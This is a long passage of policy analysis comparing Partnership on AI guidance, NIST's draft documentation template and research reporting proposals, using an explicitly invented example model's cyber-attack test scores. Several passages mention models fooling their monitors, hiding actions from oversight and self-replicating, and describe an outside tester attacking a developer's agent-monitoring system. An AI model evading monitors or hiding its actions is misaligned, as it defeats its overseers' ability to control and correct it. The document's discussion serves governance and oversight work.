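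If the example model counts as frontier, the website has no list for an open release. Partnership on AI advises developers to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider open release once they are confident in how they manage the risks.

### Closed models inside public products

The checklist for closed frontier models could leave the public with little information about a widely used model. Partnership on AI's website says closed development gives access only to staff and a few testers, but the organization wrote the November 2024 checklist for "internal deployments where models are directly integrated into products without public release". Millions of people might use such a product, yet the checklist has only eight guidelines, and none covers public reporting on the model, documentation for downstream companies or incident reporting.

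The checklist also appears to contain mistakes. It prints the definition of restricted access where the definition of closed development should be, and it refers to "guidance below" on public reporting that isn't there. The website has a different error in the same cell, where the text about the pre-systems card appears under the heading for security vulnerabilities. The checklist has the security text there but omits the card, so a developer could need the card under the website version but not under the checklist.

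If the developer of the example model ended API access and offered the model only through its own chatbot, the model would fit "restricted access" better than "closed", because the website's definition of restricted access expressly includes models behind a proprietary interface. The developer might claim that the model was now closed and publish no test results, but it would be strange to disclose less because customers had moved from an API to a chatbot.

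### Which models are frontier in 2026?

Partnership on AI lists four considerations for the frontier tier:

- The model enables significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art.
- Its parameters or computing resources greatly exceed current standards.
- It shows evidence of self-learning beyond that of current AI.
- The developer lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world through released interfaces or applications.

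The first three compare a model with others of its time. If two companies release equally capable models a month apart, the earlier one may be well beyond the state of the art while the later one only matches it, even though both could give a criminal the same help. A model could also drop out of the tier when competitors catch up, without becoming any safer.

The criterion about acting in the world has the opposite problem, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. When the guidance came out in 2023, the typical chatbot answered questions and left any action to the user. Many ordinary products now meet the criterion, including coding assistants that run commands and office assistants that send emails. A modest model that books meeting rooms would be subject to all 22 guidelines, including the one on severe risks to the labour market, while a far more capable chatbot that only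 produced text might be subject to 19.

The two versions also differ on how many criteria a model must meet. On the website, Partnership on AI asks whether any of them apply. In the November 2024 checklist, it writes that a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of them, so a developer that wanted to avoid the frontier tier could argue that one criterion isn't enough. The checklist also adds the term "agentic AI" to the criterion about actions.

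For models behind an API, the choice of tier makes fairly little difference, since 19 of the 22 guidelines apply either way. It matters much more for open weights, where developers of advanced models get 19 guidelines but developers of frontier models are advised to hold back. Read literally, that advice also applies to the meeting-room model.

The criterion could also miss a dangerous open model, because it depends on what the developer's own interface allows, and anyone who downloads the weights can connect them to tools. A developer that published only the weights of a model with strong hacking skills could claim that it hadn't released an interface for taking actions.

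A scheme meant to scale with risk can't do so if its top tier includes most ordinary products. Small developers would have to write records that have little to do with the dangers of their products, and they might reasonably ignore the list. If developers read the criteria narrowly instead, they could leave some of the most capable models without a pre-systems card. Grading actions by the damage they could do, whether someone can undo them and whether a person approves them first would be better. Measured abilities, such as the 12 of 40 tasks, could then determine the capability tier separately. Until the criteria change, a developer should publish the tier it chose and its reasons.

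Partnership on AI may not revise its deployment guidance soon. It named AI agents as the next step in its work in November 2024, but the newest post in its list of publications on the guidance dates from that month. It has since covered agents in separate reports. One of them, according to Partnership on AI, finds that software frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce the records businesses need to monitor them. Without a record of an agent's actions, a developer can't report what it did wrong.

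### Documenting what happens after release

Most of the guidance concerns what a developer can find out about its own model. In 2025, Partnership on AI examined what developers disclose about the effects of their models on the world. Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, drew on more than 30 stakeholders and collected over 70 examples of how organisations gather and publish such information. They set out four practices:

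1. Share usage information, for example by country, sector and type of use.
2. Enable and share research on indicators of social impact, such as effects on jobs, the environment and the spread of synthetic content.
3. Report incidents and disclose policy violations, including what the developer did about them.
4. Share user feedback, how users submit it and how the developer uses it.

Usage data would strengthen the entry for intended uses, the weakest part of the example model's impact assessment. If the developer published the share of requests about health or recruitment, outsiders could check whether its tests covered the uses that mattered.

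Tanjaya and Pratt identify five main obstacles: a lack of shared norms, poor incentives, barriers to sharing data, limited infrastructure and the difficulty of following open models. They recommend developing norms through consultation, which could lead to technical standards, and ask policymakers to consider where rules are necessary. NIST has cited their work, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

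Governments' documentation rules can also conflict with one another. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compares the documentation provisions of eight policy frameworks from the United States, the EU, the UK and international bodies, and warns of an "inconsistent patchwork". The comparison was published by November 2024, before the final EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53. It is useful as an argument for common rules, but it is too old to be a reliable guide to a developer's current duties.

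### The 2026 progress report

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) measures how far 13 developers had adopted the four practices. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They divided the practices into 19 processes, the activities that support each practice, as Smith (2026) explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. She lists the developers as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

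The headline ratings compare "practice leaders" with the rest of the field between 2025 and 2026.

| Practice | Progress by practice leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on social impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and disclose policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

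Partnership on AI prints the ratings twice on its summary page, and the two versions differ on how well the rest of the field shares usage information, so that rating needs checking before it is quoted.

The report finds that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Developers also collect feedback on security risks more readily than on wider safety concerns.

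Fair treatment of the people who label data is one of the few guidelines that appear in every cell of the 2023 guidance that has a list. Yet Partnership on AI found that developers had not published research on risks related to worker abuse and labour sourcing. The guidance may partly explain this, because its baseline covers how developers treat these workers but not whether they publish evidence of it.

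Because the researchers relied on public material, a company may get a low rating even if it investigates incidents carefully or reports them to a regulator, simply because it doesn't publish that work. The report is therefore a poor measure of safety, though a reasonable one of transparency. Partnership on AI itself warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which this method can't detect.

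The ratings are also coarse. Reducing 19 processes to words such as "limited" and "moderate" takes judgement, and a customer can't learn from a group's rating how one developer performed. A high rating for progress isn't evidence that a developer follows the deployment guidance, because the four practices leave out most of what a developer should do before release.

Six of the 13 developers (Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had staff in the working group for the 2023 guidance, and corporate partners help fund Partnership on AI. These ties are a good reason to want an outside check on the ratings, though they don't show that the ratings are too generous. In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public hub for tracking progress and a separate report that it describes as independent.

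## Filling in NIST's draft template for public model documentation

Partnership on AI advises developers on what to publish but leaves the layout to them. NIST AI 300-1, the initial public draft of July 2026, provides a template. Amironesei and Dunietz wrote it for public documents about AI datasets and models, including models that the public can't download. The developer of the example model could therefore use it for a system card.

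The draft uses "shall" and "should" as ISO does. Its requirements are mostly in the templates and the rules for adapting them, and the rest of the draft is advice on producing a useful document.

### Eight qualities of a useful document

NIST recommends eight qualities for the published document. The last column applies them to the example model.

| Quality | NIST's advice | Example model |
|---|---|---|
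| Correctness | Give precise facts based on evidence | The scores match the test logs |
| Comprehensibility | Write plainly and organise the text clearly | The text explains "cyber-attack task" before giving scores |
| Informativeness | Include what readers need in order to act | Both scores appear, 12 of 40 and 2 of 40 |
| Judiciousness | Leave out anything irrelevant, private or unsuitable for the public | The prompts that beat the filter stay internal |
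| Freshness | Keep the document in step with the latest version | New scores follow each update |
| Interoperability | Use standard fields, in forms that people and software can read | A web page and a structured data file |
| Findability and availability | Make the document easy to find and open | A link beside the API instructions, with no registration |
| Maintainability | Divide the text into parts that staff can replace | Test results have their own part |

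Developers are supposed to adjust this advice to their own objectives, which gives them a lot of freedom. A company that mainly wanted to protect its trade secrets could say very little about training and argue that it was being judicious. NIST does ask developers to consider outcomes that others would prefer, such as being able to examine a company's decisions about risk.

Some of the qualities conflict. If the developer published a separate result for each of the 40 tasks, researchers would learn where the model is strongest, but so would criminals. General readers would have a longer document to read, and staff would have to revise the list after every update. NIST describes these trade-offs and leaves the choice to the developer. It suggests writing different versions for different readers, which are each easier to follow but together take more work to keep current.

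### Who writes the document, and when

NIST advises developers to start writing the document during design and keep revising it. The developer can first describe the data it plans to collect, then add what it actually collected and how the model performed. Writing partial internal documents at milestones helps because the people who did the work still remember it. For the example model, testers would write up the result of 12 of 40 before anyone built the filter.

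A "documentarian" coordinates the process by bringing teams together, asking for clarification and raising concerns, but shouldn't write everything. NIST wants specialists to describe their own work, so the data team would cover the training data and the red-team lead would cover the 200 hours of testing. The documentarian can have another job, which makes the role realistic for a small company.

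Managers should provide time and money for documentation, and could recognise good work on it in performance reviews. NIST also recommends internal writing guidelines and feedback from the intended readers. For instance, if customers misread "2 of 40" as a 5% chance that an attack succeeds, the developer should explain the score better. Documenting continuously can become a burden, so NIST advises matching the process to the organisation's resources.

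According to Amironesei and Dunietz, staff often behave differently when they expect documentation to make their decisions visible. This is plausible and would be a good reason to start documenting early, but the draft's bibliography is still empty, so readers can't check what evidence supports the claim.

### The model template

The model template has eight top-level headings, called root fields. NIST also supplies a default profile, a version of the template that divides these headings into subfields to collect more information.

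| Root field | Content | Root template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying descriptors | Which model and version the document describes | Required | Required |
| 2. Intended use | The applications the developer designed it for | Optional | Recommended |
| 3. Usage rights and restrictions | Licence and other terms | Optional | Required if outsiders use the model under set terms; otherwise recommended |
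| 4. Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| 5. Training | Training data and methods | Optional | Recommended |
| 6. Evaluation | Evidence of quality, fitness for use and risk | Optional | Recommended |
| 7. Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, monitoring, incidents and retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| 8. Governance | Policies and practices the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

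Clause 5.1 sets three rules for conformity:

1. If the document includes a field, the developer must fill it with information that matches the field's description, and must leave out anything irrelevant to it.
2. If the document includes information that matches a field, that field must be present and contain the information or a reference to it.
3. Every required field must be present and filled in.

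The first two rules determine where developers put the information they choose to publish. This helps readers compare documents, because test results should always appear under "Evaluation". But these two rules don't guarantee that there will be any results to compare, because only the third rule requires developers to publish anything.

Governance is the only root field that the root template recommends but does not require. On a literal reading, NIST advises developers more strongly to describe their policies than to report how the model performed.

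### Testing a document against the root template

Suppose the developer publishes one line under "Identifying descriptors": "Example Model, version 3.2, available through our API since 4 May 2026." Assuming that "version 3.2" refers to only one model, this line conforms to the root template, even without any test results, limitations or safeguards.

The version number matters because readers must be able to tell from the required field which model the document describes. If the API had served several versions as "Example Model", that name alone wouldn't be enough.

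Suppose someone in marketing then adds "solves only 2 of 40 cyber-attack tasks" to the same line. The document no longer conforms, because a test result belongs under "Evaluation". The developer can fix this by moving the result there. It doesn't have to add the result of 12 of 40, because being informative is only recommended.

Even correctness is recommended rather than required. An assessor could argue that an invented score isn't "evidence" and so doesn't belong under "Evaluation", but clause 5.1 doesn't require anyone to check scores against the test logs.

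NIST put few universal requirements in the root template because it has to suit every kind of model, from a chatbot to a small program that predicts electricity demand. That is a fair reason, but with so few requirements, a claim to conform to the root template gives a customer almost no information about safety.

### Testing it against the default profile

Under the default profile, the developer of the example model must also provide:

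- a short description of the model
- a version identifier for the document itself, so that readers can tell a corrected edition from the original
- the licence terms, because customers use the API under set terms
- the date on which the developer will stop supporting the model, if it has planned one
- any attribution notice that the terms oblige customers to display
- if it reports separate evaluations for several intended uses, a label showing which use each one covers.

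The document can still conform without any safety results because developers may omit recommended fields, which now include "Evaluation" and its subfields for test methods and results. Third-party evaluation and measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, are optional.

NIST recommends filling in subfield 6.6, risk and impact analyses, only if someone has publicly documented negative impacts and traced them to this model or similar ones. If news reports had linked a break-in to a comparable chatbot, NIST would recommend an analysis for the example model. If no such case were public, the analysis would be optional, even though the model solved 12 cyber-attack tasks in the developer's own tests. A developer that fills in the field should describe the known residual risks and, for a generative model, the risk of illegal material such as sexual images of children.

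This condition works better for familiar risks than for new ones. The first model with a dangerous ability has no record of public harm, so the recommendation may not apply when readers most need the analysis. "Similar models" is also open to interpretation. A better condition would include the developer's own test results.

The default profile for datasets is stricter and requires a risk analysis under the equivalent condition. NIST doesn't explain why a dataset with a history of harm needs a risk analysis to conform but a model with the same history doesn't.

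The model profile also contains editing errors. The entry for version information refers to field 1.7.3, which doesn't exist, and the row for the document's version identifier has "Required" in the wrong column. Until NIST corrects these errors, a developer would be wise to give the model's version number and release date in every document.

### A stricter profile for frontier models

Anyone can write another profile for a particular industry, type of model or level of risk. It can add root fields and subfields, set criteria for their content, and specify when developers must leave information out. It can also raise a root field's status from optional to recommended or required, or from recommended to required, but can't lower it.

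This protection covers only the root template. Another profile could drop the default profile's additional requirements, so a trade association could publish a "frontier profile" that required only identifying descriptors. Developers must state whether they claim conformity to the root template or to a particular profile, and readers must then look up what that profile requires.

A profile could also be much stricter. The sketch below would make evaluation, residual risk and third-party testing compulsory for developers that claim to conform to it.

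| Field | Designation | What the developer must write | Why the draft allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Evaluation | Required | Something in each subfield below | A profile may raise an optional root field |
| 6a. Test results | Required | Number of tasks, attempts per task, score, and whether safeguards were on | A profile may add subfields and criteria |
| 6b. Residual risk | Required | What the model can still do, and why the developer accepted the risk | The same; the root field already covers risk |
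| 6c. Third-party testing | Required | The tester, its access and time, and its findings on at least one severe risk | The same |

Under the draft, a field must also be required whenever any of its subfields is required. The sketch meets this condition because "Evaluation" is always required.

The criteria for 6c are essential because without them a developer could fill in the required field by writing "no third party tested this model." Under the criteria, a developer that hasn't commissioned an outside test can't conform, although nothing requires it to claim conformity.

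The example model would fail because the developer's six red-team members are all employees, which leaves nothing adequate to write under 6c until an outsider tests the model. The developer could still report 12 of 40 and 2 of 40, with five attempts per task, and explain that both remaining tasks involve finding weak systems.

### Why the filter is outside the template

NIST limits "model" to the architecture and the trained parameters. A guardrail classifier, a separate program that checks a model's output for harmful content, belongs to the wider AI system, which the draft doesn't cover. The example model's request filter is also excluded. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its parameters, so the draft covers that safeguard.

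Amironesei and Dunietz give two reasons for the exclusion. They find too little literature on documenting whole systems to support a standard, and they haven't found a principled way to include some components but not others. If the template covered a filter, it would be hard to explain why it didn't cover a search tool or the software that stores conversations.

Suppose the example model's filter and usage logs account for the whole drop from 12 tasks to 2. A document strictly about the model would report 12 of 40 and might never mention that customers get a filtered version. Reporting only 2 of 40 would be no better, because readers need both numbers to see how much the result depends on the filter.

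The document may also miss updates to the filter. If engineers loosened the filter and customers could then get help with 9 of the 40 tasks, the model itself wouldn't have changed, so the developer could leave the document as it was and still describe the latest version of the model correctly.

A developer can avoid these problems by mentioning safeguards in the risk analysis, describing its logs under "Maintenance and monitoring", or adding a root field of its own. NIST accepts in a footnote that much of the template would still work for a model with its filters, after some adaptation. The developer of the example model should therefore publish both scores, labeled "model alone" and "with filter and logs", which the draft allows but doesn't call for.

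NIST does have difficulty drawing a boundary, but that doesn't justify leaving out safeguards that contributed to a published score. A narrower rule could require developers to name every component that was switched on during a test, which would cover the filter without making them document the whole system.

### Comments on the 2025 outline

NIST published an outline of the template in 2025 and took comments until 17 October. The comments below concern that outline or came before the July 2026 draft, so some of the objections no longer apply to the draft.

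NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) recommended providing every root field: "All fields in each template should be provided." NIST had considered covering systems as well, and received substantial interest in this, but judged that researchers and companies had less experience documenting them. It called system documentation a natural future extension.

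The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, objected to this exclusion. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST to commit to future work on the subject.

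Research by CDT's own staff gives both sides some support. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) analysed 37 proposed frameworks and 21 empirical studies of their use. It found many proposals for documenting data, models, systems and methods, but described the effects of documentation on governance as underexplored. NIST therefore has existing proposals to build on, but less evidence about which approaches work.

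CADE also reports that CDT asked for a clearer distinction between data for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. The July draft largely provides this, with separate entries for each use of a dataset. CDT also wanted developers to disclose any overlap between training and test data, since a model can score well on questions that were in its training data. The model profile has no specific field for such overlap.

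Business groups were more worried about disclosing too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the model template's flexibility but asked for less prescriptive language. It wanted NIST to remove from it the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters (settings that control training). It also warned that detailed descriptions of training data could breach licences and lead to lawsuits.

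The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for separate tiers of documentation. Regulators could see the most, companies building on the model would get technical details, and the public would get a plain overview. The alliance complained that the outline "necessarily requires" companies to disclose sensitive information. This was an exaggeration, because the outline only made recommendations and advised developers to omit proprietary information. The alliance's point about readability was stronger, since few members of the public can use a detailed account of how a company cleaned its data.

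A plain overview for everyone would leave independent researchers with too little to check. They are part of the public, and many have no contract with the developer or legal power to demand more. One public document with layers of detail would serve them better than a simplified one.

Partnership on AI also asked for plain language, mock templates, and trials by companies outside the technology sector. The July draft has no completed example, but NIST invites people to suggest examples and to report back if they try the template.

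Between the outline and the draft, NIST changed six of the root template's eight fields from recommended to optional. It also made identifying descriptors required and the template's structure compulsory for anyone claiming conformity. The template still includes the details that the Chamber wanted to remove, but developers don't have to provide them. NIST doesn't attribute these changes to particular commenters.

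No comments on the July 2026 draft appear to be public yet, so it is too early to say whether business groups are satisfied with the optional fields or whether CDT accepts the explanation for excluding filters.

### From NIST to an international standard

AI 300-1 is part of NIST's Zero Drafts pilot project, which began in March 2025. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST was responding to demands for faster standards and a wider range of experts. NIST collects input by email, from other organisations' listening sessions, and from its AI consortium. It hopes this will settle many disagreements before a formal committee starts work.

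NIST plans to submit the final text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the text as a project and SC 42 accepts it, it would then go through the usual international negotiations. NIST expects to contribute heavily but would be "just one voice among many", and it doesn't plan to maintain its own version.

The requirements could therefore become stricter if other countries want safety results to be compulsory, or looser if companies persuade the committee to remove more fields. In its outline, NIST also suggested a possible two-part standard, with detailed guidance on the fields in the second part. A developer that uses the template now should cite the July 2026 draft by date and name the profile it followed.

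The pilot's other draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST (2025) says it should help organisations choose suitable tests and fit alongside ISO/IEC's testing standards. It won't prescribe particular test methods. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline of it.

NIST published a separate document, AI 200-2, in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. AI 200-2 covers a similar subject to the missing TEVV draft but is a different document.

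Until the TEVV draft is ready, AI 300-1 has a field for reporting a test score but no accompanying standard for the test itself. The developer of the example model can enter "2 of 40" in that field, but has to look elsewhere, such as in NIST AI 800-1, for advice on whether those 40 tasks were a good test.

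## What researchers ask for beyond this guidance

Researchers have proposed more detailed rules on what developers should report about a test, and on subjects the official guidance covers only briefly, such as models a company uses internally. No law or standards body has made any of these proposals binding.

### Six proposals

The most detailed one is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria in six groups. A report should explain:

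1. which threat the test concerns, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability
2. how many questions the test has, who wrote the answer key and how graders marked the answers
3. which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on and how the testers got the best performance from it
4. the scores, their uncertainty and the results under other conditions
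5. how people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison
6. what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind and who disagreed.

Some criteria are alternatives, so a test rarely has to meet all 28. A test with written answers, human graders and a human comparison has to meet 23. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For example, one that gives a confidence interval but not the number of test runs gets half a point. The information has to be in the report itself, whereas NIST AI 300-1 lets developers fill a field with a reference to another document.

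A safety case, the structured argument that GovAI's researchers recommended to NIST, has a broader purpose. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it should cover a system from the start of development to retirement and show that the system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. If the developer of the example model started letting customers fine-tune it, the old argument would no longer be enough. McCaslin and colleagues think a model report doesn't need a full safety case, but they want the report to link its evidence to its conclusions in a similar way.

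*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on who receives the information. Governments would learn about current and planned training runs as well as risks, incidents and safeguards. Other developers and independent experts would learn about everything except the training runs and other commercially sensitive details. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own. To make companies less reluctant to report, the paper suggests anonymising what competitors see, protecting companies from liability for what they disclose, and taking a deposit that each company gets back as it reports in good faith.

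At the time of the proposal, a US executive order required developers to report on very large training runs and on red-team results, but it didn't specify exactly what the reports had to contain. The government rescinded the order in January 2025 (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026), so a mandatory version of the proposal would now need another legal basis.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that do sensitive work inside AI companies, such as writing training code or testing other models. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a description of such use. Neither specifies what information to give, according to the paper. The paper proposes 15 example disclosures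 about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, including how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors.

Transparency reports for foundation models cover more than safety. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) borrows the idea from social media companies and uses the 100 indicators of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which range from data workers' conditions to usage policies. Bernard's *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (2024) explains that the proposal calls for one central report with a fixed structure, so that readers can compare companies. Someone other than the companies would decide what the report includes.

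The sixth proposal, from the University of California, Berkeley, is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to large models, as NIST's own generative AI profile does. Version 1.1, from January 2025, marks nine steps as the minimum, including setting thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5) and reviewing all nine steps before each major decision to go ahead (Manage 1.1). NIST's profile has no suggested actions for either subcategory, so a developer using it could turn to the Berkeley profile for them.

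### How the texts compare

The table cites the clause, practice or criterion for each entry if the document numbers it. Partnership on AI entries show the practice's status for frontier models offered through an API, and Frontier Model Forum entries show the publication date. The table omits safety cases because their contents depend on the claim they support, and transparency reports because most of their indicators concern other subjects.

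| Document | Risk threshold | Reasons for deployment | Repeatable tests | Internal use | Loss of control | Outside checking | Anything mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Developer's own criteria; 6.1.2 | Managers accept the residual risk; 6.1.3 | Test measures documented; A.6.2.4 | If within the scope; 4.3 | Left to the risk assessment; 6.1.2 | Only for a certificate | Yes, for conformity; clauses 4 to 10 |
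| NIST AI 600-1 | Developer's own; GV-1.3-002 | Yes; MG-1.3-001 | Red-team instructions; MS-2.8-002 | Not treated separately | Agents as a security threat; MS-2.7-001 | Suggested for new risks; MS-3.2-001 | No |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Criteria for safeguards; 2.1, 2.2 | Yes; 5.2, 5.3 | Yes; 4.1 | Protection from unauthorised access; 3.1, 3.2 | In the definition of a model; section 1 | Independence is one factor; 4.2 | No |
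| NIST AI 300-1 | No specific field | Policies, recommended; field 8 | Methods, recommended; field 6 | Public documents only | No specific field | Optional; field 6 | Identifying descriptors, for conformity; 5.1 |
| Partnership on AI | Capability tiers instead | Safety case, recommended | Methods published, baseline | Separate list for closed models | Self-learning affects the tier | External red-teaming, baseline | No |
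| Frontier Model Forum | Yes; November 2024 | Pause if risk stays too high; November 2024 | Full methods for public benchmarks; March 2025 | Pause can cover development; November 2024 | Not among the listed risks; November 2024 | Describes current practice; August 2025 | No |
| STREAM | Score ranges; 1(ii) | Conclusion and its effect; 6(i) | Largely; groups 2 and 3 | Not treated separately | Outside its scope; 4.1 | If the developer withholds details; 4.2 | No |
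| Reporting to government | Possible trigger for a report; 4.3 | Review processes; section 3 | Test code and data; 4.3 | Current and planned training; section 3 | Power-seeking and self-replication; section 3, Appendix A | Experts receive risk reports; 4.2 | Only if a law adopts it; 5.2 |
| Internal deployments | None; section 3 | How practices are reviewed; section 3 | Public benchmark scores; section 3 | Yes; section 3 | Misalignment tests; section 3 | Sensitive details go to outsiders; section 3 | No |
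| Berkeley profile | Yes; Map 1.5 | Yes; Manage 1.1 | Not a priority step | At major stages of development; Manage 1.1 | Yes; Map 5.1 | Audits, as appropriate; Manage 1.3 | No, though nine steps are its minimum |

### Where the contrast fails

On two of the seven questions, researchers ask for little beyond what NIST already recommends. In AI 800-1, NIST tells developers to describe test methods in enough detail to reproduce them, and to document why they considered the risk low enough to deploy the model. A developer that followed both recommendations closely would have most of what STREAM requires on those points.

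The two texts differ mainly in who can read the information they ask for. A developer can follow AI 800-1 while keeping the full test methods internal, but STREAM gives credit only for information in the public report. Even with that information, an outsider might not be able to repeat the test, since McCaslin and colleagues accept that it may involve a private version of the model or private questions.

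Researchers also leave some of the hardest decisions to the developer. Under STREAM, the developer chooses which score ranges count as evidence of danger, and it could receive full credit for a very lenient range if it explains that range clearly. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if the test behind it is badly flawed, so nobody should use its STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar limit, though readers of a STREAM report can at least see a lenient range and object to it.

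### The differences that matter most

The most useful addition is a check on what developers withhold. STREAM lets a developer leave a dangerous detail out of its report without losing credit, but only if the developer gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Readers then know that someone outside the company has seen the missing material. NIST and the Forum discuss sharing sensitive details with trusted outsiders, but neither requires it of developers who withhold those details from the public.

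Researchers also want developers to disclose more about elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance. The Forum recommends sharing these details only within trusted networks. To get full credit under STREAM, a developer must describe the prompts, tools and time limits in its public report, or provide an outsider's statement if the details are too sensitive.

Researchers give loss of control far more attention than the guidance does. NIST's AI 800-1 is especially odd because the draft can cover a model as "dual-use" on the grounds that it could help to evade human oversight through deception, but its guidelines address only harm that people cause deliberately, not accidents. A developer whose model hid its actions from the company's own monitors would find little in the practices about what to record. The Berkeley profile would have the developer assess this danger, and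 the 2026 proposal would have it publish results from tests for the danger.

Internal use is a related gap, since a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. For instance, a model that writes training code could pass a flaw on to its successor. As an example of what outside scrutiny can find, Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The disclosures they ask for also cover models that customers can use, as long as staff use them for sensitive work too, so a company couldn't avoid the disclosures by also selling the model.

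In ISO 31000, "risk treatment" includes transferring a risk or accepting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) deliberately uses the narrower term "risk mitigation", which covers only measures that make harm less likely or less severe. If the developer of the example model bought insurance against lawsuits over cyber-attacks, it would have treated part of its own risk in ISO's sense, but the companies that criminals might attack would be no safer.

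### What the proposals would add to the cyber record

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological tests but expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The table shows what their proposal and two others would add to the file behind entry R-17, which already has the threat profile, the scores for each step of the attack and the decision to release. All the new details are invented.

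| Proposal | Addition | Entry for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, 1(iii) | An example task, and whether it is typical | A task on finding a misconfigured server, of average difficulty |
| STREAM, 2(iii) | Who checked the tasks and their scoring | Two outside specialists, who removed three faulty tasks before testing |
| STREAM, 4(i) and 4(ii) | What a score means, and its uncertainty | One success in five attempts counts as solving a task; 30 of 200 attempts succeeded |
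| STREAM, 4(iii) | Results under other conditions | 15 of 40 without safeguards and with a network scanner |
| STREAM, 5(i) | A human comparison | Five outside testers solved 31 of 40 on average, with two hours per task |
| STREAM, 6(ii) | What would have changed the conclusion, and who knew in advance | A score above 4 of 40 with safeguards; sent to a government institute before testing |
| STREAM, 6(iii) | A forecast | Better tools could raise the score without safeguards to 16 within six months |
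| STREAM, 6(iv) and 6(v) | Time to consider the results, and disagreements | 14 days; one tester wanted a trial with 50 customers first |
| Reporting to government, Appendix A | Software components and data centres, for governments only | A list of each, with known security flaws |
| Reporting to government, Appendix A | Evidence of self-replication | None in the tests |
| Internal deployments | Use by the developer's own staff | 80 engineers use a version without the filter; it works for up to six hours without human steering |

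The entry on how testers counted successes could change a reader's view of the main result. The model solved 30% of the tasks (12 of 40) at least once, but only 15% of its attempts (30 of 200) succeeded. The 30% figure is more relevant to a criminal who can keep trying.

The human comparison is even more informative. A model that solves 12 tasks is well behind professionals who solve 31 in the time allowed, but the same score would be alarming if they had solved only 10. However, having five people spend up to two hours on each of 40 tasks could take 400 hours, twice as long as the whole red-team exercise. A developer that can't run such a comparison can still get full credit under STREAM by explaining why and offering another point of comparison, such as a more capable model's score or an expert panel's judgement.

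Most of the other additions would take a few sentences each because the developer already has the information. The entry on internal use is the exception. R-17 covers criminals who use the API, so nobody had a reason to ask what the developer's own engineers did with an unfiltered version. That version can solve all 12 tasks and probably needs its own entry in the risk register.

### Studies of safety frameworks against standards

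Other researchers have compared developers' safety frameworks with established ways of managing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the largest comparison here, uses 65 weighted criteria to score the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit. Its researchers adapted the criteria from AI standards and from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They justify this demanding benchmark by arguing that the public may expect as much assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries.

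This method gives much more detail than asking whether a company has a framework. However, the weights are a matter of judgement, and a framework only states what a company intends to do. A company could score well and then ignore its own policy, or score badly because it left a sound practice out of the document.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, finds that the frameworks don't fully align with international risk management standards, tend to cover only some kinds of risk, and typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. It still calls them the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standardised external audits.

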